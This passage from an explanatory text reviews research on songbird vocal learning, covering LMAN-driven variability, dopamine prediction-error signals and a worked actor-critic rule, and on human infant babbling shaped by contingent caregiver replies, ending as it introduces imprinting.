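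Aronov, Aaron Andalman and Michale Fee removed or silenced HVC in nine birds between 33 and 44 days old, and cut its connection to RA in three more. All twelve still produced almost unchanged subsong. When the team silenced LMAN in birds younger than 45 days, subsong stopped completely. Many LMAN neurons also changed their firing just before a syllable began or ended, typically with a burst about 17 milliseconds before it began. LMAN is therefore a source of the babbling itself. It can still generate similar sounds in adulthood, because adults that lost HVC went back to sounds like subsong, within 20 minutes when the researchers silenced HVC with a drug.

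Once plastic song begins, HVC and LMAN both contribute to it. In *Vocal Experimentation in the Juvenile Songbird Requires a Basal Ganglia Circuit*, Ölveczky, Andalman and Fee (2005) silenced LMAN with a drug in birds about 55 to 72 days old. When the birds next sang, usually within an hour and a half, they sang each syllable nearly the same way every time. The drug removed about three-quarters of the difference in variability between these juveniles and adults singing to a female. In the bird whose recovery the paper illustrates, the variation returned by the next day.

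LMAN activity during singing was itself highly variable. The correlation between a neuron's firing patterns from one repetition of a motif to the next averaged 0.05, compared with 0.90 for neurons in the adult motor pathway. Using a drug to block the receptors that carry most of LMAN's input to RA also reduced song variation, without noticeably changing the average sound of the syllables. The drug affects other inputs to RA too, so this result is weaker evidence than silencing LMAN directly. *Bidirectional scaling of vocal variability by an avian cortico-basal ganglia circuit* reports that increasing LMAN activity makes song more variable.

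### Why practice needs variation, and then less of it

Suppose a bird is learning the pitch of one syllable. The pitch he currently produces on average is m, and the pitch in his template is T. Each attempt comes out at m + ε, where ε is a random deviation with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. An internal signal, which involves dopamine, gives the attempt a score s that is higher the closer it comes to T:

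s = −(m + ε − T)².

A simple rule for trial-and-error learning compares each score with the average score s̄. It moves m towards deviations that scored better than average and away from those that scored worse, at a learning rate η:

change in m = η(s − s̄)ε.

If deviations above and below m are equally likely, the average change over many attempts is

2ησ²(T − m).

Without variation, σ is zero and m never changes, however wrong it is. Doubling σ makes learning four times as fast. But the average squared error of an attempt is

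(m − T)² + σ²,

so even when m has reached T, the bird still misses by about σ each time.

If he starts 100 hertz too low, and each attempt with a σ of 50 hertz closes 1% of the gap on average, m is within 5 hertz of the target after 300 attempts, but individual attempts still miss by around 50. With a σ of 5 hertz from the start, m would take about 30,000 attempts to get that close, though he would then sing accurately. He therefore does better to start with a lot of variation and reduce it as he improves.

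Scharff and Nottebohm showed what can happen when a young bird's song stops varying too soon or varies for too long. They destroyed LMAN in four juveniles aged 40 to 47 days. In the bird whose songs the paper illustrates, plastic song had become highly stereotyped by the day after surgery. As adults, the four sang unusually few notes, in monotonous sequences. Birds with damage to Area X, an earlier part of the same loop, had a normal number of notes, but the notes were long and variable and the song never became fully stable. Scharff and Nottebohm suggested that LMAN keeps the song changeable while Area X carries information needed to improve it.

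However, permanent damage to LMAN both removes variation and causes connections in RA to mature within days, perhaps because RA loses chemicals that LMAN normally supplies. This rapid maturation may be part of the reason the damaged birds stopped learning. Silencing LMAN for a few hours avoids this problem but is too brief to show what a bird would fail to learn over several weeks.

As the bird matures, HVC's connections to RA become stronger and LMAN's become weaker, which probably accounts for much of the fall in variation. Adult males still sing more variably when alone than when courting a female, and their LMAN activity is also more variable then.

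Both practice and age seem to end the changeable period. *Vocal practice regulates singing activity-dependent genes underlying age-independent vocal learning in songbirds* reports that practice alters the activity of genes linked to vocal learning and prunes the contact points on RA neurons, without depending closely on age. Mori and Wada found other changes in gene activity in the motor pathway that followed age even in deaf birds. These birds could practise but could not hear the results, and their songs took far longer to become fixed. Hearing his own progress may therefore help a bird settle on a song early, while ageing eventually fixes the song whether or not it is good.

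## How a young songbird grades its own singing

A young zebra finch practising alone gets no food and no reaction from other birds, yet over about two months he turns subsong into a copy of his tutor's song. Something in his brain must distinguish better attempts from worse ones. The leading explanation is that he compares the song he hears himself sing with his template, and that the result changes the level of dopamine in his song circuits. Dopamine, a chemical messenger, also signals unexpected food and other outside rewards.

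### A rule that includes an expectation

The trial-and-error rule for pitch in the previous section compared each score with the bird's average score. A fuller version also describes how he keeps track of that average. As before, m is his average pitch, T is the pitch in his template and ε is the random deviation on one attempt. This time the score s is simply the distance from the template, with a minus sign so that closer attempts score higher:

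s = −|m + ε − T|.

The bird's brain keeps an expectation V, which is the score he has been getting lately. The difference between the score and the expectation is the prediction error δ:

δ = s − V.

After each attempt, the pitch and the expectation both change:

change in m = ηδε

change in V = αδ,

where η and α set the speed of each change.

Suppose a bird sings a note at 600 hertz that should be at 620. He is usually 20 hertz off, so V is −20. Let η be 0.01 and α be 0.2. On the first attempt ε is +8, so he sings 608 hertz and scores −12. That is 8 above the expectation, so δ is +8 and m rises by 0.01 × 8 × 8 = 0.64 hertz, to 600.64. V rises to −18.4. On the second attempt ε is −5, so he sings 595.64 hertz and scores −24.36, which is 5.96 below the expectation. Because δ and ε are now both negative, their product is positive and m rises again, by about 0.30 hertz, so the bad attempt also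 teaches him to sing higher.

Computer scientists call this an actor–critic rule. The actor produces the behaviour, here the pitch m, and the critic predicts how well it will score. Without the critic, the first attempt would have counted as a failure, because −12 is below zero, and m would have moved 0.96 hertz in the wrong direction. Such mistakes cancel out over many attempts, but they make learning noisier.

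Qi's 2024 Duke University doctoral dissertation, *Dopamine Dynamics Drive Birdsong Learning*, gives another reason to expect a relative score. If dopamine tracked the raw similarity between a bird's song and his tutor's, beginners would have almost none, although they have the most to learn, and adults would have a great deal, although their songs have stopped changing. But dopamine neurons in adult finches fire fewer than four times a second on average.

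The brain also needs a way to apply δ to the right variation at the right moment in the song. Michale Fee and Jesse Goldberg proposed one in 2011. In their model, Area X, in the basal ganglia, receives timing signals from HVC, a copy of the current variation from LMAN, and dopamine from a midbrain region called the ventral tegmental area (VTA). When signals from HVC and LMAN reach the same cell together, they leave a temporary chemical tag on the synapse from HVC, which marks the variation the bird tried and when. Dopamine then supplies the prediction error. A rise in dopamine strengthens tagged synapses, and a fall weakens them.

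### Making a bird hear mistakes

The first recordings of such a signal came from adult birds. In 2016 Vikram Gadagkar and colleagues played a burst of noise over one syllable of a male's song in a random half of his renditions. As Qi recounts, dopamine neurons projecting to Area X fired less after a distorted syllable and more after a clean one. The clean syllable was just his ordinary song, but it apparently counted as a success because he had come to expect noise.

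In a second version, noise covered one syllable about 50% of the time and another about 20% of the time. The gap in firing between clean and distorted renditions was larger for the syllable distorted more often. The rule above does not quite predict this, because V shifts both scores equally and leaves the gap unchanged. It does predict a larger rise in firing after a clean rendition of the syllable distorted more often. Because these neurons fire only about three times a second, their rate cannot drop much, so the rise may account for most of the gap.

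Dopamine also changes what adults sing. If researchers play noise only when a finch sings a syllable above or below a certain pitch, he gradually shifts the syllable's pitch to avoid the noise. He shifts it much less if they destroy the dopamine neurons that project to Area X or block D1 dopamine receptors there. In experiments without noise, researchers have also used light to activate or suppress those neurons' axons whenever a finch sang a syllable at a chosen pitch. Activation made that pitch more common, and suppression made it rarer.

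A bird might experience a burst of noise as an unpleasant outside punishment rather than an error in its song. *Dopamine Depletion Affects Vocal Acoustics and Disrupts Sensorimotor Adaptation in Songbirds* (Saravanan, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2019) describes a gentler manipulation. Bengalese finches wore headphones that played their own song back at a shifted pitch, and depleting their dopamine disrupted their ability to correct for the shift. The shifted pitch is closer to a natural mistake, but the experimenters still created it.

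### Dopamine during ordinary practice

In March 2025, two teams reported recordings from young finches whose song nobody had distorted. Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (*Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, 2025) followed six males. The birds lived with their parents until they were about 47 days old, by which time a finch has normally memorised his tutor's song, and then lived alone. From day 61 to day 100, the team recorded their song and tracked dopamine in Area X, using a protein that glows when dopamine binds to it and an optical fibre to carry the light out.

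The researchers described every rendition of a syllable with 124 acoustic measurements and treated the syllable's typical form after day 90 as the finished version. A rendition counted as relatively good if it was closer to the finished version than the previous 11 had been on average. Since any singing raises dopamine in Area X, the researchers subtracted each syllable's average dopamine response for the day from the response to each rendition.

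Dopamine rose significantly after the best tenth of renditions for 24 of the 25 syllables studied, and fell significantly after the worst tenth for all 25. Between these extremes, the response increased steadily with quality. The changes occurred about a quarter of a second after the syllable began. Correcting for loudness made no significant difference, so the birds' vocal effort is unlikely to explain the result.

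Kasdin and colleagues then tested whether dopamine reflected a mismatch with the finished syllable or a prediction error. The dopamine response was larger when the current rendition was better and smaller when recent ones had been better, and older renditions had less effect. The rule above weights renditions in the same way. With α at 0.2, the latest score makes up 20% of the expectation, the one before it 16%, and the last 11 together 91%. The length of history that best fit the finches' responses varied between syllables but also averaged 11 renditions.

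Dopamine also predicted how the song would change. In each run of 150 renditions, the team identified the change in sound associated with the most dopamine. Over the next 600 renditions that day, the syllables moved in that direction more than they did in shuffled data. When a syllable's development changed direction sharply, dopamine was correlated with the new direction and not the old one, which suggests that the pattern wasn't just the song continuing to drift the way it already was. These results are correlations, and Kasdin and colleagues note that establishing a cause would require raising or lowering dopamine during particular syllables in young birds.

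The other team, Qi, Schreiner and colleagues (2025), also found in *Dual neuromodulatory dynamics underlie birdsong learning* that dopamine follows the quality of individual renditions, but they graded the songs differently. In the version in Qi's dissertation, which covers 21 syllables from five juveniles, one artificial neural network reduced a picture of each syllable to 32 numbers, and a second used those numbers to estimate the bird's age when he sang it. If a bird was 70 days old when he sang a syllable and the network estimated 73, the rendition counted as three days ahead of his age.

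Dopamine was higher for the 10% of renditions that sounded most mature for the bird's age than for the 10% that sounded least mature. It was also higher after the largest improvements on the previous rendition than after the largest declines. How mature one syllable sounded usually did not predict how mature the next syllable in the song would sound. That independence could help because a dopamine response lasts longer than a syllable and spills over into the next one. Over many renditions, the spillover should average out.

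The guessed age normally advanced by about a day per day, so Qi could also measure how much a drug slowed learning within a single day. Silencing Area X in five juveniles almost completely stopped their progress, and blocking D1 receptors there in seven juveniles greatly reduced it. The birds did not sing significantly less with either drug, and the syllables kept their usual pitch, length and other acoustic features.

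Experiments with a drug that acts all day show that learning needs dopamine, but not that the bird learns from the rise and fall of dopamine from one rendition to the next. Dopamine could simply have to be present for learning to occur, a permissive role that some researchers have also proposed for retinal waves. The adult experiments with light are better evidence that the bird learns from these changes, because the effect depended on which renditions coincided with the light.

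### Whether dopamine depends on the tutor's song

Both teams graded a young bird's singing against his own later singing rather than his tutor's song, which makes the results harder to interpret than they first seem. If dopamine rose after arbitrary variations and pushed the song towards them, the finished song would contain those variations, and every rise would look in hindsight like a response to progress. Both studies could therefore have produced their main result even if dopamine did not depend on the template at all.

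Kasdin and colleagues found that when a young bird was adding a feature of his tutor's syllable to his own, he released more dopamine during renditions with that feature than during renditions without it. This is the best reason to think that the dopamine signal reflects what the bird memorised. Qi also describes earlier, less specific evidence, in which juveniles' songs failed to become more like their tutors' after researchers destroyed the dopamine neurons that project to Area X or blocked D1 receptors there for a long period. That work shows only that copying needs dopamine.

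### A second signal that is needed but does not grade

Dopamine in Area X rises whenever a finch sings, however well or badly. The dopamine neurons in the VTA do not fire more than usual during normal singing, so something else must cause this rise. Qi traced it to acetylcholine, which certain cells in Area X release near the ends of the dopamine axons. Electrically stimulating HVC released both acetylcholine and dopamine in Area X. A drug that blocked acetylcholine's nicotinic receptors reduced the dopamine released by stimulating HVC but not the dopamine released by stimulating the VTA. The command to sing therefore seems to raise dopamine through acetylcholine in Area X, and the VTA seems to add the signal that grades the song.

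Qi and colleagues report that young finches need both dopamine and acetylcholine to learn, but that only dopamine tracks how good a rendition is. However, one of three analyses in the dissertation found more acetylcholine on the most mature tenth of renditions than on the least mature tenth, while the other two found no relationship. Richard Mooney, who led the work, says in Duke Today's *A Hit of Dopamine Tells Baby Birds When Their Song Practice Is* (2025) that learning "basically comes to a halt" without either signal. In the dissertation, though, birds with blocked D1 receptors still improved a little, perhaps because the drug missed some receptors or other receptor types contribute.

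The birds sang about as much with either drug as without. If the general rise in dopamine made singing attractive to a young finch, blocking it should have made him sing less. A finch's motivation to practise thousands of times a day therefore probably does not depend on these receptors in Area X.

### Where a new improvement is stored

Fee and Goldberg proposed that the first changes occur at synapses in the basal ganglia. In *A synaptic locus of song learning*, Schreiner, Brudner and colleagues (2026) looked for those synapses in juveniles by switching off particular connections inside and outside the basal ganglia circuit. They found that birds need one set, running from cortex-like areas into the basal ganglia, both to acquire rapid improvements and to express them. When the researchers shut these synapses off, the song went back to a less mature form, according to Duke University School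 of Medicine's *How songbirds learn to sing, one brain connection at a time*. The latest gains evidently depended on these connections at first. Downstream parts of the song circuit took them over across a period of hours.

The team also briefly increased activity in the basal ganglia. They measured learning by comparing each bird's earlier and later attempts, and by that measure the birds learned faster. The changes were permanent, but the songs could become worse copies of the tutor's. A large η in the rule above has a similar effect because each attempt then changes the pitch more, including attempts that scored well by luck, and the bird can overshoot the target.

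### Singing to a female

Adult males do not seem to grade every performance. HHMI, a research institute that funds Gadagkar, describes experiments in which the dopamine error signal was strong while a male practised but fell sharply when he sang to a female. His song also varies less when he sings to her, so δ and ε are both small, and the rule would change his song very little. This would protect a finished song during courtship. The dopamine surges returned when the female called during his song, so the system that evaluates his practice can also respond to an audience.

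The dopamine signal also changes with skill. *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong* reanalysed public data from *Dual neuromodulatory dynamics underlie birdsong learning*. In those data, dopamine surged at the start of the motif at about 89 days of age, but not at about 70 days. When animals are trained to work for food, the dopamine response often shifts from the food to an earlier event that predicts it. Starting a well-practised song may come to predict a good result in the same way, but the comparison is inexact because a song has no separate cue or delivery of food.

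### How the brain could compute the error

The rule requires the distance from the template, which some circuit has to compute. One candidate is an auditory area called Aiv, which projects to the VTA. According to Qi, the Aiv neurons that project there respond to noise that interrupts a bird's song, but not to his normal singing or to noise while he is silent. Stimulating them lowers the firing of dopamine neurons, and stimulating them whenever a syllable has a certain pitch teaches the bird to avoid that pitch. Another input to the VTA, from the ventral pallidum, has the opposite effect and carries signals related to both errors and expectations.

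These cells behave as if they had access to a record of the correct song. *Correctness is its own reward* (2025) presents a computer model of how they might acquire it. Researchers usually assume that a bird stores the tutor's song in one place and compares his own song with it in another. In the model, a single circuit stores the tutor's song and makes the comparison.

The circuit receives sound, and also a timing signal from song areas such as HVC that marks each moment t of the song. Let x(t) be the response that the sound alone would produce, and c(t) the amount that the circuit subtracts at that moment. What remains is

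r(t) = x(t) − c(t).

While the young bird listens to his tutor, inhibition grows stronger wherever cells keep firing at a given moment. Eventually c(t) matches the tutor's sound, and the tutor's song hardly excites the circuit. When the bird later sings, the same timing signal brings the same subtraction, so

r(t) = x(t) from his own song − x(t) from his tutor's song.

The cells stay almost silent when the bird sings a correct note, but some of them fire when it sings a wrong one. The bird therefore doesn't need a separate record of the tutor's song, because the connections that cancel the song are its memory of it.

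The researchers built four versions of the circuit, each with learning at different connections, and compared them with the activity of neurons in an auditory area of adult finches. The comparison covered birds singing normally, singing with bursts of noise, and singing after losing their hearing. The version that learned through inhibitory cells matched the neurons best. It first became more sensitive to errors in general, and the tutor's song later became the sound that excited it least. The team then used the size of the error as a negative score for a simple actor–critic learner, which learned to reproduce pictures of adult songs.

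This shows that the idea can work, but the evidence that finches do it is indirect. The recordings came from adults, months or years after the stage at which the circuit is supposed to learn. The model also needs a usable timing signal while the bird is still only listening. HVC neurons respond to a tutor's song at that age, and the model's circuit still learned when the timing started out irregular, but nobody has shown that HVC provides that timing in a young finch. The simulated learner also had an easier task than a bird, because it combined ready-made pieces of sound, one syllable at a time, and did not have to control breathing or a vocal organ.

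The model also explains only the learned part of the template. A circuit that cancels whatever song the bird hears would cancel an isolate's long, monotonous syllables as readily as normal ones. But the pupils that Fehér and colleagues raised with isolate tutors shortened those syllables, so something outside the circuit must cause the correction.

### Reward learning without an outside reward

A finch practising alone still appears to learn from reward, because dopamine acts on his song much as it acts on a rat's lever-pressing. An experimenter decides which of the rat's actions earn food, but the finch's standard for success is already in his brain, so a sound can count as a success even if it has no other benefit to him.

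He inherits part of that standard, the bias towards the songs of his own species, and learns the rest from his tutor. Birds with the same learning rule can therefore perfect different songs.

In the rule, each attempt changes the pitch m and the expectation V but not the target T. If the target drifted towards whatever the bird sang, his scores would improve without his song improving. On this account, the experience a finch generates by singing teaches him how to reach a standard he had before he began.

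It is less certain whether he values that standard, in the sense of seeking a good match for its own sake. The template keeps rewarding the same song for weeks, as a value would. But the birds whose learning Qi blocked kept singing as usual, so a finch's urge to sing does not seem to depend on getting better at it.

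## Infant babbling and the replies it draws

A young finch can practise alone because he already has a standard for judging his song. Human infants also babble when alone, but their babbling often draws a reply from someone who can already speak. Like any motor babbling, it provides data on what muscle commands produce, in this case sounds. It also provides data on how other people respond.

### The stages of babbling

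Newborns cry, cough and burp, but they also make short, quiet, vowel-like sounds. Warlaumont (2020) describes these as the earliest protophones, sounds that are clearly playful or communicative but, unlike a cry or a laugh, have no set meaning. At about three months, infants also squeal, growl, whisper, blow raspberries and produce full vowels (Lopez, Walle and colleagues, 2020, *Adult responses to infant prelinguistic vocalizations are associated with infant vocabulary*). In marginal babbling, they combine a consonant with a vowel, but too slowly to pass for speech. Canonical babbling starts at around seven months, with syllables such as "ba" or "da" that move from consonant to vowel as quickly as in speech. First words follow at around twelve months.

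Deaf infants help show whether these stages reflect a maturing voice or depend on what infants hear. In their early months they coo, squeal and growl much as hearing infants do, so the drive to use the voice seems to be inborn. But in 1994 Rebecca Eilers and D. Kimbrough Oller reported that hearing infants began canonical babbling, which contains well-formed syllables, at 3 to 10 months of age, while infants with severe or profound hearing loss began at 11 to 49 months. Deaf infants who got hearing aids earlier tended to start earlier. Similarly, deafened finches still sing but develop few well-formed notes.

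Deaf infants can't hear their own voices or other people's, so the delay shows that hearing matters but not which of these sounds an infant needs. Deaf infants may also direct the same drive into hand movements. In 1991 Laura Ann Petitto and Paula Marentette described two deaf infants, both with signing parents, who babbled with their hands, repeating meaningless movements built from the elements of sign language.

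### Replies that change the next sound

Michael Goldstein, a psychologist now at Cornell University, began by studying how female cowbirds, which cannot sing, influence the males' song. In *Social interaction shapes babbling*, Goldstein, King and West (2003) tested whether mothers' reactions could influence babbling in a similar way. According to a KSL news report, the experiment involved 30 mothers with eight-month-old babies, divided into two groups of 15.

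Each pair first spent half an hour getting used to a playroom. The next day they returned for three ten-minute periods. In the first and last, they played as they would at home. In the middle period, mothers in one group silently moved closer, smiled and touched the baby whenever it made a speech-like sound. The other babies were yoked controls, whose mothers reacted in the same ways but on a cue from Goldstein that was unrelated to what the baby had just done.

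Babies who got prompt reactions vocalised more, and their vowels and syllables became more like those of mature speech. The control group did not change. The mothers were silent, so the babies cannot have been imitating them. Both groups received similar amounts of attention, so attention alone cannot explain the difference. The improvement persisted into the last ten minutes. But eight-month-olds can probably already make the more mature sounds at least occasionally, so the reactions may have made those sounds more frequent without teaching the babies new ones.

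In a second experiment, Goldstein and Schwade (2008) asked mothers of nine-and-a-half-month-olds to say speech sounds to their babies, either in reply to babbling or at unrelated times (*Social feedback to infants' babbling facilitates rapid phonological learning*). Only babies who heard the sounds as replies changed their babbling. They took up the sound pattern but not the particular sounds. A baby who heard "dada", for instance, might produce more syllables made of a consonant and a vowel, without favouring *d*.

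The replies taught the babies, but only when they came at the right time. Their content affected what the babies did next, which is harder to explain as a reward for old habits. The babies also generalised from the examples, so they weren't simply mimicking them.

Researchers disagree about why the timing matters. A prompt reply may act as a reward, or it may arrive when the baby is paying attention. Suárez-Rivera and Lockman suggest several mechanisms that could work together, including attention, stronger links between events in memory, and a feedback loop that keeps the infant engaged. A live partner also seems to help infants learn to distinguish speech sounds. *Foreign-language experience in infancy* (Kuhl et al., 2003) found that American infants between nine and ten months old learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds over 12 sessions with live speakers, but learned nothing measurable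 from recordings of the same speakers and materials. A live speaker differs from a recording in more than timing, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of prompt replies.

### How babbling changes the speech infants hear

Infants also affect what their parents say. Elmlinger, Schwade and Goldstein (2019), in *The ecology of prelinguistic vocal learning*, compared what parents said just after a baby vocalised with what they said at other times. The replies were shorter and used a narrower range of words. The variety of words in the replies also predicted how mature the baby's sounds were, while the variety in the parents' other speech did not. Short utterances should be easier to learn from because the baby has fewer word boundaries to find, or none if the reply is a single word.

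Parents also answer some sounds more readily than others. Language Magazine describes an experiment with 40 nine-month-olds and their mothers. Researchers recorded babies' sounds and actions, recombined them and played them to the mothers, who responded more to the more mature babbling. The researchers controlled what each mother saw and heard, so her own earlier behaviour could not have produced the difference.

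Together these findings describe a loop. Suppose that a fifth of a baby's sounds are speech-like, and that a parent answers 60% of those and 30% of the others. Out of 100 sounds, the 20 speech-like ones get 12 replies and the other 80 get 24, so a fifth of the sounds get a third of the replies. If the baby tends to repeat sounds that got an answer, the speech-like share grows. Once it reaches half, speech-like sounds get two-thirds of the replies (30 of 45), and the total has risen from 36 to 45. This can happen without the parent planning or noticing it.

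The percentages are invented, but studies of natural interaction have found both parts of the loop. *A hypothesis on a role of oxytocin in the social mechanisms* cites evidence that adults are more likely to respond to a child's speech-related sounds, and that the child's next sound is more likely to be speech-related if the last such sound got a response.

Such a loop would act as a curriculum that the infant helps to set, since better babbling changes the replies. Lopez and colleagues looked for its effects at home, using day-long recordings of 53 infants aged about 13 months. They coded half an hour from each, choosing periods when the infant was most vocal or exchanged the most sounds with adults. Parents reported that infants could say more words if they both produced more canonical syllables and heard more replies that resembled their own sounds, such as "ball" in answer to "ba". This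 fits the loop, but infants who already know some words may also be easier to answer with similar sounds.

### Expecting an answer from a stranger

By about five months, infants behave as if they expect their voices to have an effect. *Learning how to Learn from Social Feedback*, a study by Steven Elmlinger, Goldstein and colleagues, tested two-month-olds and five-month-olds. According to Newswise, an experimenter played face to face with each infant for a minute, then stopped responding and kept a neutral expression for two minutes. The two-month-olds babbled as before, while the five-month-olds produced a burst of intense babbling and then fell quiet.

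Psychologists call this rise and fall an extinction burst. Goldstein compares it to pressing a lift button repeatedly when the lift does not come. The infants had known the experimenter only briefly, so they had probably formed the expectation with other people. Infants with more responsive caregivers expected more of the experimenter, but this is a correlation, and infants who vocalise a lot may also make their caregivers more responsive.

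Other studies suggest that the change is gradual and does not always happen by that age. In *Culture-specific pathways to the emerging sense of agency in early vocal development*, Diprossimo, Wefers and Kärtner used a similar procedure with infants from Münster, Germany, and from Kichwa families in rural Ecuador. Neither group showed a reliable burst at four and a half months, though the German infants trended towards one.

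### What has to be built in

Infants may be born with a special interest in people, and learn from replies because they come from people. Or they may be born noticing whatever responds promptly to them, and become interested in people because people do this more than anything else does. Goldstein favours the second view, and suggests that an infant needs only a "contingency detector" at the start.

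The main evidence is an experiment with a remote-controlled car, reported in *Contingency Enables the Formation of Social Expectations About an Artificial Agent*, by Venditti, Goldstein and colleagues. *Timing is everything when it comes to infant learning and development* gives the number of infants as 64, and The Sector's *Responding to babble helps to drive baby language learning* describes the procedure. Infants of seven and eight months played in a large room with either the car or an unfamiliar person, with their caregivers present. When some infants babbled, the car rolled forward and played a vowel from a speaker, or the person made a similar sound, smiled and touched the infant's shoulder. These replies came about as often as a caregiver's would. For the yoked controls, the car or person did the same things on a schedule unrelated to the infant's sounds.

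After ten minutes of this, or twenty by another account, the car or person stopped responding for two minutes. Infants in every group became more vocal, but the increase was largest among those who had played with the responsive car. They also grabbed and moved the car and directed most of their attention to it, while other infants looked more to their caregivers. Since the control car looked and sounded the same, novelty cannot explain the responsive car's larger effect. The timing of a machine's responses can evidently lead an infant to treat it as a partner, at least for a few minutes.

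The experiment does not show what infants are born with. By seven months, they have spent a lot of time with people who answer them. They could have learned from those people that things that answer are worth talking to, and applied this to the car. It is also hard to interpret why infants responded more to the car than to the responsive person, because the car is also a toy that a baby can pick up.

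Younger infants provide a better test of Goldstein's view. *Co-dependency of exchanged behaviors is a cue for agency attribution in 10-month-olds* describes an experiment in which the psychologist John Watson hung a toy above the cribs of two-month-olds. For some, the toy moved when they moved their heads. These infants moved their heads more and began to smile and coo at the toy, but yoked controls, whose toys moved regardless of what they did, did not. Two-month-olds could already have learned something about people, but infants that age in Elmlinger and Goldstein's study did not yet react when a stranger stopped answering.

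Infants can also detect when their own voice causes something to happen. In *Did I just do that?* (Keren-Portnoy, Daffern and colleagues, 2021), six-month-olds learned within five minutes that their vocalisations produced a visual reward. Diprossimo, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption*, seated 30 infants aged five to six months in front of a toy monkey that repeated their sounds, with no adult in view. Over three minutes, the infants vocalised about 5% more in each successive 15-second interval. The increase was no longer significant when the researchers left out the first interval, and there was no yoked group, so the infants may just have been warming up. When the monkey stopped responding, they showed no significant burst of vocalising. They may have needed more time with the monkey, or not cared enough about it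 to try to get it to respond again.

Some researchers think infants rely on more than the timing of replies. The psychologist Tibor Tauzin argues that infants also track what a partner does in response and how, because they draw conclusions about partners that timing alone could not support. In Beier and Carey's *Contingency Is Not Enough* (2013), infants and adults watched an unfamiliar object respond to an experimenter as if in conversation. Whether they regarded the object as an agent with intentions depended on the social context as well as the pattern of turns. But those infants were watching others interact, and timing may matter more when an infant's own actions produce the reply. *The Interaction Engine*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, goes further. It proposes that people have a suite of specialised abilities for interaction, including rapid turn-taking, that appear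 to be largely universal, and that children use these abilities to acquire their own language and culture.

A detector would also not be enough by itself, because noticing that a toy responds gives an infant no reason to make it respond again. Watson's two-month-olds repeatedly made the toy respond, and smiled. So Goldstein's simpler account must also include some built-in liking for contingent responses, or for the control they indicate. This assumes less than a built-in interest in people, but it is still a preference and not only a form of attention.

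### Where adults seldom answer

Infants may not need frequent replies to learn to speak. Casillas, Brown and Levinson (2020), in *Early Language Experience in a Tseltal Mayan Village*, made day-long recordings of ten children in southern Mexico, aged from two months to three years. Tseltal families carry infants for much of the first year and expect them to watch what others are doing instead of being the centre of attention. People spoke directly to the children for an average of 3.6 minutes an hour, yet babbling, first words and first word combinations appeared at about the usual ages.

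This is a strong objection to the claim that children need constant conversation to reach these milestones, but a weaker one to the loop itself, because Tseltal mothers do reply. *Immature vocalizations simplify the speech of Tseltal Mayan and US caregivers* (Elmlinger, Goldstein and Casillas, 2022) counted a mother's utterance as a reply if it came within two seconds of the child's vocalisation. Tseltal mothers replied to about 21% of their children's vocalisations, and American mothers to about 41%.

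A child who vocalises often can get plenty of replies even from a mother who answers only one time in five. The Tseltal children vocalised about 466 times in an hour of recording, and their mothers directed an average of 73 replies to them. The American infants heard about 14 replies in a 15-minute play session, or the equivalent of 55 an hour. These totals are not a fair comparison of the two cultures, because the Tseltal children were older (16 months on average, compared with seven and a half) and a quarter of each Tseltal hour came from especially active periods.

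Replies also made up about half of what the Tseltal mothers said to the recorded child, compared with 14% for the American mothers. Some of this is coincidence, because a mother who spoke at random times would sometimes speak just after her child. With 466 vocalisations an hour, the two-second windows after them cover at most 932 seconds, or 26% of the hour. The Tseltal figure is well above that, but mothers and children may both talk more at busy times of day, which would raise the figure even if the mothers weren't replying.

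In both groups, replies were shorter than other utterances and more often a single word. The American mothers also used fewer different words in their replies, but they made only a sixth as many replies as other utterances. A smaller sample of speech usually contains fewer different words. When Tseltal mothers spoke to the recorded child, they made about as many replies as other utterances, and the two sets contained equal numbers of different words. Utterance length is therefore better evidence that babbling simplifies what infants hear.

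Jin, Méndez Girón and colleagues (2023), in *Vocal maturity predicts adult responsiveness in a Tseltal Mayan community*, found that adults there also respond more to mature sounds. *Mother-Infant Contingent Vocalizations in 11 Countries* covered 684 mothers and their five-and-a-half-month-olds, from Argentina to South Korea. Rates of vocalising differed widely between communities, but across the whole sample mothers tended to speak just after their infants stopped. However, mothers who talked more did not have more talkative infants, so more speech from the parent does not simply lead to more babbling.

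Children who get few replies may also learn in other ways. Casillas and colleagues found that the Tseltal children heard directed speech at nearly four times the usual rate during the busiest times, and these short bursts may teach a lot. *The function and evolution of child directed communication* (2022) raises the possibility that overheard speech compensates where adults seldom address children. If so, the loop could make learning to speak faster or easier without being necessary for it.

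### Whether infants come to want replies

The babbling experiments measured sounds, but they also suggest that infants want something from other people. An infant who babbles more when a stranger goes quiet is apparently trying to get the stranger to respond again. The infant may value the response itself, or may only want the touch or play that usually comes with it.

The infants smiled at Watson's toy and kept it moving even though it gave no comfort. Contingent responses can therefore be attractive without any further benefit. If that attraction is present very early, experience could teach infants where to find responses and which signals produce them without changing the attraction itself. They would then seek out people, and some people more than others, for the same reason they sought the toy.

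In a randomised trial in the United Kingdom, Salter, Bannard and colleagues tested whether more responsive care affects how infants approach other people (*Learning mechanisms influencing infants' early socio-pragmatic abilities*). They sent families links to short videos three times a month, starting when the infants were about six months old. One group's videos encouraged caregivers to respond to their infants' communication, while the other's covered diet, teeth and physical development. At twelve months, the researchers analysed home videos from 125 families and counted how often each infant showed an object, gave one to the caregiver, pointed, or vocalised while looking at the caregiver's face.

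Caregivers in the first group gave about 40% more replies that were relevant to what the infant was communicating about. Their infants also tried to communicate more often, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance in the main planned test (p = 0.054, even with a one-tailed test). A second planned analysis, which accounted for the caregiver's education, showed an effect. Salter and colleagues conclude that responsive care causes infants to communicate more, which is plausible but stronger than the first result supports.

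Even a clear increase could be explained in two ways. The infants might have come to enjoy sharing attention more, or they might have enjoyed it just as much and learned that pointing works. To tell these apart, researchers could introduce infants from both groups to a new partner who answers every point, and give them time to learn this. If the groups had differed only in their expectations, they should soon point equally often. A lasting difference would suggest that the replies had changed how much the infants wanted to share attention.

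## Imprinting: an inborn preference that chooses what is learned

A human baby cannot follow anyone, so it uses its voice to bring people closer. A chick or duckling can walk soon after hatching and has to keep up with its mother, so it must quickly learn to recognize her. It does this through filial imprinting, which *Mechanisms of Avian Imprinting* (Bolhuis, 1991) defines as the process that narrows a young animal's social behaviour to a particular object or kind of object.

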